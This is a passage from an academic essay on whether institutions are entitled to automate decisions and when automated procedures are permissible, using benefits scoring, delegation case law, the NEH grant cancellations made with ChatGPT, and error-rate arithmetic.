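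### Entitlement without a permissible procedure

Suppose a judge, lawfully appointed by a democratic state, is hearing a case within her jurisdiction. She has to decide whether the defendant will wait for his trial at home or in prison. She is behind with her work, so she tosses a coin, and he goes to prison.

1. The judge is entitled to decide where this defendant waits for trial.
2. It is wrong to decide this by tossing a coin.
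3. If an entitlement to decide made every procedure permissible, the coin toss would be permissible.
4. So an entitlement to decide does not make every procedure permissible.

Few people would deny the second premise, but the reason for it matters. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas and colleagues borrow Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrariness. A decision can be arbitrary because it is inconsistent, so that people in the same position get different results and can't plan around the rules. It can also be arbitrary because the rule behind it has no justification, even if officials apply it consistently. Their example is a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes.

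A judge who jails defendants by coin flip acts arbitrarily in both ways. She could cure the inconsistency by jailing every defendant with an odd case number, but she would still be acting wrongly. Barocas and colleagues add that deciding such a grave matter this way disrespects the person concerned. They also note that governments often have a legal duty to act on a rational basis, because people cannot take their case to a rival government.

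The judge was entitled to decide the matter even though she decided it unacceptably, so the first premise withstands the objection that she was only ever entitled to judge, not to toss coins. An appeal court would normally set her order aside and have a judge decide the matter properly. It would not conclude that the courts had no authority over the defendant, or that a passer-by could have made the order instead.

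The example shows that the benefits agency has to defend the score on its merits, and that citing the statute does not do this. The score may still be permissible, since a score of 0.9, unlike a coin toss, is based on evidence about earlier claims. Nor does the example rule out chance in every case, since a lottery may be the fairest method available when two families have equally strong claims to one council flat.

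### If authority rests on results

Both arguments separate an institution's right to decide from how well it decides. Instrumentalists about authority reject that separation. Stone and Mittelstadt attribute this view to Richard Arneson and Joseph Raz, among others, and describe it as holding that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. Similarly, under Raz's normal justification thesis, an authority binds people if following it helps them act on reasons they already have. Because how well an institution serves people depends partly on its procedures, better procedures can help give it the right to decide, and worse ones can weaken that right.

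Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, find an implicit belief in much of AI ethics that a system's legitimacy ultimately depends on how often it produces the right outcome. If that belief is correct, the firm with the accurate software may have a point.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) replies that using power wisely does not remove the objections to it. He imagines that A governs B, C and D for good ends. If no rules constrain A, the others are still exposed to whatever A may do next. If A alone decides which ends are good, and the others disagree but cannot influence A, they are neither A's equals nor governing themselves. Good procedures do not fully solve this. Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on what the company may remove from its platform, often reaches reasonable decisions by procedures that Lazar calls impeccable.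 But Facebook decided on its own to create the board, so he thinks it lacks the authority to govern. He allows that using power well gives someone a strong claim to authority, but holds that the wider political community must still license them.

An instrumentalist can resist much of this. The risk that A will behave badly in future is itself a result, so it already counts against A. Lazar takes equality and self-government to be valuable in their own right, which instrumentalists like Arneson dispute. The Oversight Board will look unauthorised to people who already think authority comes from the community, but others may see a body that does its job well.

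Experiments cannot easily settle the matter. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer. They did think it fairer when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. That suggests people value having a say independently of the outcome. But Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the participants may have just discovered that no better division was available. Either way, the study measured only perceived fairness.

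If instrumentalism is true, the coin-toss argument still holds, because coin tosses usually produce bad results. But the instrumentalist will defend it on narrower grounds. If research showed that judges did no better than chance in close cases, the instrumentalist would have reason to welcome the coin as quicker and cheaper, whereas someone who objects to coin tosses as disrespectful would not.

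The argument from Ana and Ben holds only in part. An instrumentalist must accept that the quality of decisions bears on who may decide. But the two questions still differ, because entitlement depends on whether an institution does better than the bodies that could replace it, across all the decisions it would make and over a long period, while permissibility depends on whether one procedure is an acceptable way of making one kind of decision.

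The benefits agency could be the best available body to run income support and still stop payments by score alone, even though hearing claimants first would prevent most of the mistakes at little cost. It would still be entitled to run the scheme, but it would be using the wrong procedure by the instrumentalist's standard. The firm might have the more accurate score but be unable to handle appeals, emergencies or a change in the law. Its accuracy would then be a reason to buy the software, but not to put the firm in charge.

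### Limits on a power, and wrongs that good ends outweigh

Whichever theory of authority is right, the two questions affect each other in at least two ways. First, those who grant a power may attach conditions to it. Parliament might let the agency stop a payment only after an official has considered the claimant's reply. If the agency then stops payments based on a score alone, it acts ultra vires, beyond its legal powers, and cannot rely on the statute to defend its action. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that procedural faults can make an exercise of power illegitimate in this way.

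A public body can exceed its power by breaking the conditions attached to it, but meeting those conditions does not give power to a body that was never granted it. The tax office, for example, could follow every rule in the benefits statute and still have no power under it. Not every mistake breaks a condition, because limits on power usually leave room for human error, as Stone and Mittelstadt note.

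A procedural fault may also count against a body's legitimacy when no statute forbids it, but then something other than illegality must explain why. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that government by algorithm is illegitimate because it is opaque. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* answers that opacity has this effect only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This seems right as far as it goes, since nobody objects to an inscrutable random number generator drawing lottery tickets. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the larger claim that agencies undermine the state's right to govern through law when their automation weakens reasons, participation, records and appeals. It uses a sociological framework in which legitimacy depends on public recognition, so its claim bears most directly on perceived legitimacy.

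The other connection is that a sufficiently important end can justify an action even by an illegitimate institution. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime had no right to rule, but preventing murder mattered so much that the regime was justified in enforcing those laws, though this did not make it legitimate. Similarly, a junta may be right to keep the pension software running if pensioners would otherwise go hungry.

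Lazar limits this kind of justification to cases where nobody could achieve something comparably good by less objectionable means. Emergency powers against a grave and urgent threat may qualify, but only while the emergency lasts. If the junta could hand the pension system back to elected ministers next month without interrupting payments, the pensioners' need would no longer justify keeping control of it. Lazar also thinks that, in the meantime, a pensioner who receives exactly what she should may have no valid complaint about that decision as the person it affects. She and her fellow citizens can still complain together, because they have a right to settle who governs them and how.

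### Whether automation creates a new power

So far the institution's entitlement has stayed fixed while its procedure varied, but automating a decision might reopen the question of entitlement. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for broad and direct public participation in decisions about AI. One of his objections is that these calls do not respond to any demand for legitimation.

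As his critics report it, Himmelreich's argument is that power needs democratic legitimation if, for example, it is coercive or has pervasive effects on people's lives, and that AI has neither feature on its own. AI always operates inside an institution that already has the relevant powers. The benefits agency could stop payments before it bought the software, and it still can. If its power was legitimate before, Himmelreich sees no new power to legitimate.

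Stone and Mittelstadt reply that an increase in coercion is the wrong thing to look for, because legitimacy concerns the relation between those who decide and those who are subject to the decision. A new relation can arise without more coercion if new parties join in deciding or existing ones gain a different power. Their example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Courts could detain people long before COMPAS existed, but it gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that had previously belonged to the state, and it gave judges a complex and opaque basis for their decisions.

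Agencies change their forms, training and filing systems all the time, and the reply, taken literally, would absurdly require a fresh mandate for each change. Stone and Mittelstadt avoid this by assuming that existing legitimate powers need no further legitimation, and by requiring it only for new parties, different decisions or "substantially different decision-making processes". The dispute is then about which differences are substantial. Himmelreich seems right about software that raises every pension by the rate in the statute, since it leaves the parties and the power much as they were. But stopping payments before anybody has read the claimant's reply looks like a different power from the one caseworkers had, and if a supplier chose the threshold of 0.9, the supplier is also a new party.

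This answer complicates Stone and Mittelstadt's position. If a large enough change in how an agency decides creates a new relation, then the question of how it decides is less separate from the question of who is entitled to decide than their criticism of other writers suggests. They can consistently reply that a change of procedure may raise the question of entitlement without answering it. If so, nobody can check an agency's entitlement once and then ignore how it works.

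Wielinga and Buijsman raise a different objection to Himmelreich's argument. Social media networks and search engines have pervasive effects only because of their algorithms, so no institution had that power beforehand. Public agencies already had their powers, but elected politicians often have not chosen the systems that agencies use. Research on Dutch municipalities found that civil servants adopted such systems at their own discretion. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that these systems dominate citizens, who have no say in how the systems will shape their lives. They accept that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate people in this sense, but it could still be oppressive, for instance if nobody had listened to the groups it affected.

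Himmelreich could answer that civil servants make many choices under delegated authority, including which software to use. But his remedy is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, so the practical disagreement over public agencies may be small. His argument also concerns only who holds power, so it does not address the claimant's objection to the score.

### Whether legitimacy comes before fairness

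Much research on automated decisions asks whether a system treats different groups fairly. Barocas and colleagues hold that questions of legitimacy should come first. They argue that debating how a fundamentally unjust institution distributes its decisions is at best a waste of time and at worst helps sustain the institution. If people fear that facial analysis will be used for oppression, making it equally accurate for every racial group does not address their fear. Critics often argue about bias because that case is easier to make, but this can backfire, since many firms have found it fairly easy to equalise their decisions between groups without addressing whether those decisions are legitimate.

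Barocas and colleagues ask whether automation is permissible before asking whether it is fair. Stone and Mittelstadt cite this argument with approval, but they first ask whether the people in control are entitled to that control. They apply this question to a British government trial of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot powered by ChatGPT that answers questions about public services. In their view, giving OpenAI control over how the public deals with the government may be illegitimate, and this needs to be assessed before anyone discusses the chatbot's benefits.

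Both claims are sound when somebody is deciding whether to introduce a system. If the tax office has no right to stop benefit payments, a finding that it would stop them at equal rates for men and women is no reason to let it. But once a system is in use, its unfairness may need correcting even if the institution has no right to run it. Suppose the junta's software underpays pensioners from one ethnic minority. The junta's opponents may be unable to remove it for years, and correcting the software would help those pensioners now. They can demand the correction without conceding that the junta should be running pensions.

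The order of the questions is also less strict for permissibility than for entitlement. A score whose mistakes fall mostly on disabled claimants may be unacceptable for that reason, so answering Barocas and colleagues' question about whether to use a system at all will sometimes require judging its fairness first.

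## Whether an institution's authority carries over to a model and its makers

A statute that lets a benefits agency stop improper payments gives that power to the agency. It does not mention the analyst who assembles the training data, the company that sells the software or the engineer who sets the threshold, although each of them affects who loses money. Either the agency's authority extends to these people, or they are using a power that nobody gave them. Whether it extends to them is a question about institutional legitimacy, so showing that the model's scores are accurate would not answer it.

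### The choices behind a score

Building the model starts with defining what it should predict. "Improper payment" could mean a payment obtained by fraud, any payment above what the law allows, or any payment that a caseworker once decided to stop. A model trained to find overpayments of every kind will treat a claimant whose wages the agency recorded wrongly much like one who hid a second job. A statute would probably distinguish between the two, but the model will do so only if whoever defined its target thought to include that distinction.

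Somebody then chooses which past claims the model learns from and which facts about each claim it may use. If investigators used to concentrate on self-employed claimants, the records will contain more proven cases among the self-employed, whatever the true rate. If the facts include how often a claimant has moved house, moving can count against her. A legislator who proposed such a rule would have to defend it in debate, but an analyst may include the data because it was already in the database.

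The threshold sets how much weight the agency gives to one kind of mistake relative to the other. Call the harm of stopping a proper payment W, and the harm of letting an improper one continue M. Suppose the scores are reliable, so that a claim with score p has a probability p of being improper. The expected harm is (1 − p) × W if the agency stops the payment and p × M if it doesn't, so stopping does less expected harm only if p is above W / (W + M). A threshold of 0.9 therefore makes sense if wrongly cutting off a claimant is nine times as bad as missing an improper payment, and a threshold of 0.8 makes sense if it is four times as bad. An engineer who lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 to meet a savings target has more than halved the weight the agency gives to a claimant's loss, perhaps without realising it. Standard software often uses 0.5 unless someone changes it, which amounts to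 treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

When an agency uses a language model, an official writes a prompt that tells the model what to do with each file. There may be no threshold to set, but the prompt's wording has a similar effect. Asking whether a file contains any sign of an improper payment will flag far more people than asking whether it proves one. If the prompt does not define "improper", the model's answer depends on how people used the word in its training text, which the company that built the model selected for other purposes.

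Someone also has to decide how the model's output is used. The head of the agency may announce that caseworkers remain in charge, while a supervisor asks them to explain their decisions only when they depart from the score. Most caseworkers will then follow the score, so the supervisor's instruction will affect decisions more than the announcement does.

### Policy that nobody authorised

The programmers of Colorado's benefits system were presumably trying to write down existing law, but they ended up changing it. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the usual procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers the public's comments. The system ended Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits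 that appeared in neither federal nor state law. It refused food stamps to people with drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law, and required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars. According to Calo and Citron, programmers usually introduce such errors through mistakes or inattention, and seldom through malice.

Nurses in Arkansas used to visit disabled residents at home to assess how much care they needed. In 2016, the state's Department of Human Services, hoping to save money, hired a software company to build an algorithm to make the assessment instead. The system cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", and some severely disabled people spent hours without access to food, medicine or a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. The agency and its partners also admitted that they had missed the errors the claimants found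 and in many instances lacked the expertise to detect them. Calo and Citron add that New York was still using the same algorithm, so one set of design choices was affecting home care in two states.

Hiring a supplier does not in itself transfer power from officials to the supplier. A company that codes a rule exactly as officials wrote it has made no policy. Officials can also make a supplier's threshold their own by working out its trade-offs and then choosing to adopt it. The problem arises when a supplier fills a gap that officials do not know exists. The Arkansas agency could hardly have adopted its supplier's choices, since it could not say what they were.

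### Passing on a delegated power

Under an old legal rule, *delegatus non potest delegare*, a person who holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. The reasoning is that the legislature chose a particular body, with its own membership and accountability, and that body has no right to substitute another. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a port manager had suspended some London dockers. The law gave the power to discipline dockers to a local board, which had left the matter to the manager. The English Court of Appeal held that the board could not do this and that the suspensions were void.

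The rule would halt government if it had no exceptions, because ministers hold thousands of powers that they cannot exercise in person. *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) supplied the main exception in English law. An official had signed a wartime order requisitioning a food factory, and the owners objected that the minister responsible had never considered it. The court held that when a suitable official acts in a minister's name, the law treats the act as the minister's own. The minister has therefore not delegated the power, and still answers to Parliament for the official's work, including for choosing an unsuitable official.

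Parliament can rule out the exception. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order detaining him, and the court read the legislation as requiring the Secretary of State to consider the case personally. So the seriousness of a decision can affect how senior the person making it must be.

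American courts draw a similar line between staff and outsiders. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court presumed that an agency may delegate a power to its own subordinates unless Congress indicated otherwise, but not to outsiders unless Congress clearly allowed it. Outsiders may still gather facts and give advice if the agency reviews their conclusions itself before adopting them.

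Software does not fit this scheme well, because a minister cannot question a model about its conduct or discipline it, so the reasons for trusting staff do not extend to it. It may be a tool that an official uses to reach her own decision, like a calculator, rather than a delegate. (Whether its output legally counts as a decision is a separate question.) But the people who build the software can be delegates. If the benefits agency stops payments based on a supplier's scores that it cannot check, it has done much the same as letting the supplier's staff decide claims. An agency that tests the scores on its own cases and rejects some of them is closer to taking advice.

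### If agencies hold power because of their expertise

The rule against passing on power assumes that the agency should have that power. Calo and Citron argue that automation can weaken the case for this assumption too. The US Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress. On the standard account, Congress may hand some of it to agencies because the world has become too complex and changeable for legislators to manage alone, while agencies can develop expertise and respond quickly. Yet agencies are increasingly buying systems that they do not understand and that leave hardly any room for discretion or for giving reasons. An agency that governs through such a system no longer uses the qualities that justified giving it power, so the justification weakens.

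This argument is about who should decide, although its evidence concerns how agencies decide. Earlier critics mostly asked how to restore protections such as fair hearings after a machine had replaced a person. Calo and Citron ask whether there is still good reason to have the agency. They would keep agencies and let them use software, but they recommend choosing tools that strengthen agencies' expertise and flexibility. They blame much of the turn to automation on a hostile political climate and a lack of money.

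The argument depends on what officials need to know. A doctor can use a scanner well without being able to build one, because she knows what the images mean and when to distrust them. Similarly, a benefits agency need not understand every calculation behind its scores if its staff can test the results and recognise bad ones. Arkansas is a strong example for Calo and Citron because its officials could not do even that. Their argument would be much weaker against a tool that only its makers could explain but whose mistakes caseworkers regularly caught.

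Legislatures also delegate for reasons that have little to do with expertise. Parliament hands benefit claims to an agency mainly because there are too many for it to decide, and software that processes claims faster serves that purpose. Legislators may want to keep individual cases away from party politics, or to let someone else take the blame for an unpopular decision. Calo and Citron cite Edward Stiglitz's article *Delegating for Trust* for the view that expertise is the dominant justification for delegating, but Stiglitz argues that trust matters as well. Agencies have to follow procedures and defend their reasons in court, so they can show the public more easily than legislators can that they acted on proper grounds.

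The objection narrows Calo and Citron's conclusion without refuting it. Whether automation undermines an agency's power depends on why the legislature granted that power, and there are often several reasons. If the main reason was the volume of cases, the agency still has a reason to exist when its officials do not understand a system, though the system may be unacceptable because of what it does to claimants. If the main reason was trust, an unexplained system is damaging even when the agency's experts understand it. One bad system is also weak evidence about an agency's other work. Arkansas had good reason to stop using that algorithm for home care assessments, but the same department might have been running its other programmes competently.

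### The humanities grants

Congress wrote into statute its reasons for delegating authority to the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients got letters cancelling their grants, which were worth over $100 million in total. The letters carried the name of the endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) reconstructed who had actually made the decisions.

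Under the 1965 statute, a chair appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate awards the grants, with advice from a council. The council consists of the chair and 26 private citizens whom the president selects for their knowledge of, or commitment to, the humanities. The chair generally may not approve or reject an application before hearing from the council. The council may let the chair act alone on applications for $30,000 or less, but it must review those decisions afterwards, and they may not commit more than a tenth of the year's funds. Congress had therefore considered who could delegate power to whom, and had limited the money involved.

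In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. In response, the endowment's staff rated the grants made since January 2021 for their connection to these subjects. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit the president had created by executive order within his own office. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or assessed a humanities project before.

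Fox pasted into ChatGPT the short descriptions of the grants that the staff had marked as having no such connection. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told the model to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a project to digitise old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, and discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences. It answered no for a project in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature.

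Every choice a benefits agency would face in building its score came up here, and McMahon's account shows who made each one.

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| What to look for | The president's orders named the subjects, and Fox turned one of them into a question. |
| What "DEI" means | Nobody. Fox gave no definition and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. |
| What evidence to use | Fox and Cavanaugh, who relied on spreadsheet descriptions and read no applications. |
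| How strong a connection was enough | Fox, by asking whether a project related "at all" to DEI. |
| Whether to accept the answers | Fox. The government could not name one grant that he spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. |
| Which grants to cancel | Fox and Cavanaugh, over some objections from McDonald. |

The second row describes the oddest case, because OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had not set out to classify humanities grants and nobody had asked it to. Yet the way it trained its model helped to determine which scholars lost their funding. In Arkansas, a supplier had at least agreed by contract to build an assessment tool.

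McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, but he noticed that some of the explanations made no sense. He later said he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for this purpose. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their funding, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the endowment. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

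### What the judge decided

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grant holders without a trial, finding no real dispute about the material facts. She held that the cancellations were ultra vires because DOGE had no statutory authority to choose which grants to end. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that Congress did not create DOGE and that DOGE's role was purely advisory. The president's orders left grant decisions to agency heads, and McMahon added that an executive order could not have given DOGE a power that Congress had withheld. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but McMahon called his name on the letters a fig leaf and did not believe him, given his email and his inability to explain why some grants survived and others did not.

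She also found that the cancellations breached the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because officials had penalised some grant holders for views the officials associated with DEI and others for a perceived association with the Biden administration. She found that the cancellations breached the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection as well, because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. Fox, for instance, agreed with ChatGPT that a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans was DEI because it focused on "a singular race".

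The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", and that once officials adopt a model's classifications, those classifications are the government's own. The government was therefore responsible for everything the model produced, even though neither the model nor the men who used it had any authority to decide.

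Collins (2026) reported the next day, in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, that it was unclear whether the government planned to appeal. The endowment has begun restoring the grants, according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website.

A scholar who received one of the letters would have had good reason to think that the endowment's chair had considered her grant and decided against it. It took a lawsuit to find out who had made the decision. When McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025, before the parties had exchanged evidence, she thought the claim about DOGE's authority was unlikely to succeed. The government later offered 27 documents as the complete record, none of which mentioned DOGE's part in the process or ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after she ordered a fuller search.

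### Whether the chair could have done the same

The finding that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants concerns who made the decision. It would stand even if Fox and Cavanaugh had followed a far better procedure by convening expert panels, reading every application and cancelling only grants whose holders had abandoned their work.

The constitutional findings concern how the decisions were made, so they would apply equally if the chair had made the decisions himself. Even if McDonald had written the prompt and signed every letter by hand, the process would have been unlawful, because it penalised people for their views and used race and religion to choose among them.

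The chair's statutory power to cancel grants on such a scale is also doubtful. If a grant holder substantially fails to fulfil the purposes of an award, the statute lets the chair consider that failure in future applications, forbid the use of the endowment's name or require a disclaimer. McMahon found nothing in it that allowed anyone to revoke grants wholesale because a new administration disliked their subjects. Federal regulations do permit an agency to end an award that no longer serves its priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". It is less certain how far a chair could go when acting alone and on lawful grounds, since McMahon could rule against DOGE without deciding that question.

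The judge did not decide the grant holders' further claim that cancelling grants en masse, without considering each one, was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies must act. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and her other findings already gave the grant holders the same remedy. The ruling therefore does not establish that an agency may never use ChatGPT to review grants, or that a one-line answer from a model is always an insufficient basis for ending one.

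That complaint still has moral force, which is easiest to see in a case without the other faults. Suppose Congress had clearly authorised the chair to cancel the grants of people who had stopped work, and he asked ChatGPT whether each project description suggested that work had stopped. He would have the authority to decide, and his ground would be lawful and unrelated to anyone's views or race. But applicants write those descriptions before the work begins, so they contain no evidence about whether it later stopped. A historian who lost her grant this way could fully accept the chair's authority and still say that he should not have decided that way.

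The chair could instead have a model search progress reports for signs that work had stalled. Staff would read the reports it picked out and ask the grant holders for an explanation before he decided. McMahon's order would not prevent this, since it leaves the endowment free to act on lawful and individualised grounds. The model would then advise the chair, who could reject its advice, roughly as the endowment's expert reviewers have always done.

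## Accuracy and good grounds for a decision rule

The most common argument for automating a decision is that software makes fewer mistakes than officials. This argument is about whether automation is permissible rather than who has the authority to decide, since deciding well does not by itself give anyone that authority. Suppose a benefits agency tests its officials and a machine learning model on the same 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are improper. The officials flag 60 per cent of the improper claims and mistakenly flag 3 per cent of the proper ones. The model flags 80 per cent of the improper claims and 2 per cent of the proper ones.

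| | Officials | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Improper claims flagged | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Improper claims missed | 800 | 400 |
| Proper claims flagged | 2,940 | 1,960 |
| Share of flagged claims that are proper | 71% | 55% |

The model is better on both counts, but about 55 per cent of the people it flags did nothing wrong. Proper claims outnumber improper ones by 49 to 1, so flagging even a small share of the proper ones produces many mistakes.

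Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, call this 55 per cent the false discovery rate and distinguish it from overall accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly. The model's overall accuracy is 97.6 per cent and the officials' is 96.3 per cent. But a rule that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 2,000 improper claims. An agency that advertises a system as "97.6 per cent accurate" therefore tells the public very little.

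### What happens to the people flagged

If a flag only opens an inquiry, the case for the model is good. The agency writes to 3,560 claimants instead of 4,140 and finds 400 more improper payments. Fewer people are wrongly flagged than before, and although they have to find their payslips and may worry for weeks, they keep their income in the meantime.

If a flag stops the payment, 1,960 people lose money they are due. The agency's original threshold of 0.9 made sense if wrongly stopping a payment was nine times as bad as missing an improper one. With reliable scores, at least nine in ten claims above that threshold would be improper. Fewer than half of the claims this model flags are improper, so it must use a lower threshold or overstate the risk. If stopping an improper payment prevents one unit of harm and wrongly stopping a payment causes nine, the model would prevent 1,600 units and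 cause 17,640. Officials who stopped payments on their own first suspicion would prevent 1,200 and cause 26,460. The model would do less net harm than the officials, but stopping no payments would do less than either.

The officials read the claimant's reply before they stop a payment. Suppose the replies clear nine in ten of the people wrongly flagged and nobody else. The officials then stop 294 proper payments, compared with 1,960 for a model that stops payments directly. So the model looks better if the agency compares flags, but much worse on wrongful stoppages if it compares final decisions. If the agency used the model only to choose whom to write to, wrongful stoppages would fall to 196.

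### Consistent rules and good reasons

Fewer mistakes would also not show that the model's decisions rest on good grounds. Creel and Hellman distinguish arbitrariness as inconsistency from arbitrariness as a lack of good reasons, and automation affects the two differently.

Automation can largely cure inconsistency, since a fixed model gives identical files the same score. Language models are a partial exception. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites tests by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 often gave different answers to exactly the same legal question. Some did so for up to half of the questions, even with the randomness setting at zero. These models are now old, but an agency using a newer one would still need to check whether it answers the same question consistently.

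Automation can make it worse to decide without good reasons, because a model may learn an accidental pattern and then apply it to everyone. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) describes a system that appeared to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans. It had learned to tell the hospital's own scans from those made with a portable scanner, which stamped the word PORTABLE on its images. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance and have a scan on the way, so the stamp predicted the disease, but only at that hospital. Similarly, a benefits model might raise the fraud score of everyone who files at a certain office because a fraud ring once used it, while a caseworker who suspected that office would affect only her own files.

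Creel and Hellman, however, deny that a decision is wrong just because it is arbitrary. They mostly discuss employers and lenders. An employer whose software rejects good applicants for no sensible reason is pursuing his own interests badly, and applicants have no general right that he pursue those interests well. The moral problem arises when many employers use the same software, or different software trained on the same data, because one person may then be shut out of much of the labour market. Such a serious harm needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule cannot provide one.

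A benefits agency has less freedom than an employer to decide arbitrarily. Creel and Hellman accept that arbitrariness can be wrong where the interests at stake create a duty of accuracy, as in criminal justice, or where people have relied on announced criteria. Both exceptions plausibly apply to income support, since claimants need the money to live on and the statute states the conditions for getting it. The agency also has no competitors, so a single bad rule can exclude someone completely.

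As a remedy, they propose choosing at random, for each decision, among several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, so that no applicant is rejected everywhere. This is reasonable for employers when nobody has a right to the job, but it suits the agency less well. A claimant who meets the statutory conditions has a right to her payment, and random selection would bring back the inconsistency that automation was supposed to remove. Random selection might still be useful for choosing which claims to review, because the same innocent person would be less likely to face an inquiry every year.

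A rule can also be accurate without resting on good grounds. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of runners who all buy shoes from one supplier, which makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue. If runners with bigger feet are faster, a coach who picks everyone in blue shoes will get a fast team. But the colour of the shoes does not make anyone fast, and the method will fail when the supplier changes its colours. Other predictive facts are objectionable because people are not responsible for them. For this reason, many American states limit how far car insurers may count events such as a death in the family, even though these can lead to financial trouble and so to more insurance claims.

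The agency's score also relies on facts that are not themselves grounds for stopping a payment. Under the statute, a payment is improper if, for example, the claimant earned too much or left the country, but not because the claimant moved house twice in a year. Moving may be decent evidence that something has changed, and so a reason to ask. If the agency stops the payment based on the score alone, it treats moving house as if it were a condition for losing benefit. Officials also have to act on incomplete evidence, but before they stop a payment they have to conclude that the claimant fails some condition in the statute, and they can say which one.

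### Seven flaws in predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that such problems recur wherever organisations use predictive optimization to forecast individuals' futures. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight important ones in detail. They identify seven recurring flaws.

One problem is that the target a developer can measure may not match the real aim. Wang and colleagues give the example of ImpactPro, a tool that selected patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need but had it predict healthcare costs. Because people have unequal access to care, costs are a poor guide to need, and the tool underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the health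 system may have wanted to cut costs. If so, costs were the right target, and the objection is to the aim. The benefits agency could face either criticism if it trained its model to predict how much money it would recover.

Another flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but if she is leaving because she is moving to another city, extra tutoring will not keep her. The decision can also change the outcome. Courts may set higher bail for people they expect to reoffend, and higher bail can make reoffending more likely. At the benefits agency, a model might correctly pick out people who are about to be overpaid because their working hours change every week. Stopping their payments would prevent the overpayments, but so would a weekly text message asking for their hours, without leaving them unable to pay the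 rent. The model's accuracy gives no reason to prefer one response to the other.

Jon Kleinberg and co-authors defend the use of prediction with the example of an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect whether it rains, so the decision requires only a good forecast. They think many policy problems are like this. Wang and colleagues reply that they came across no real problem in which one could find the best response without knowing its effects.

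Models also become less accurate when the people they assess differ from those in the training data. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for American bail hearings, using 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Some places that use it have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending rate found in that data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Similarly, if the share of improper claims at the benefits agency fell from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a model with the same error rates would catch 160 improper claims and wrongly flag 1,996 proper ones. The share of flagged claims that were proper would rise from 55 to 93 per cent.

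Even with ideal data, much of what people do is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS, with access to 137 facts about each defendant, did about as well as a simple formula that used two. They also describe a tool for predicting sepsis that the company Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals. Epic reported a score of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means perfectly separating patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, but a later study measured 0.63.

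This objection is weaker against the benefits score than against a bail score, because whether a payment is proper usually depends on facts that already exist. But that also weakens the case for relying on the score, because the agency can ask a claimant for her payslips, whereas a court cannot find out today whether a defendant will commit a crime next year.

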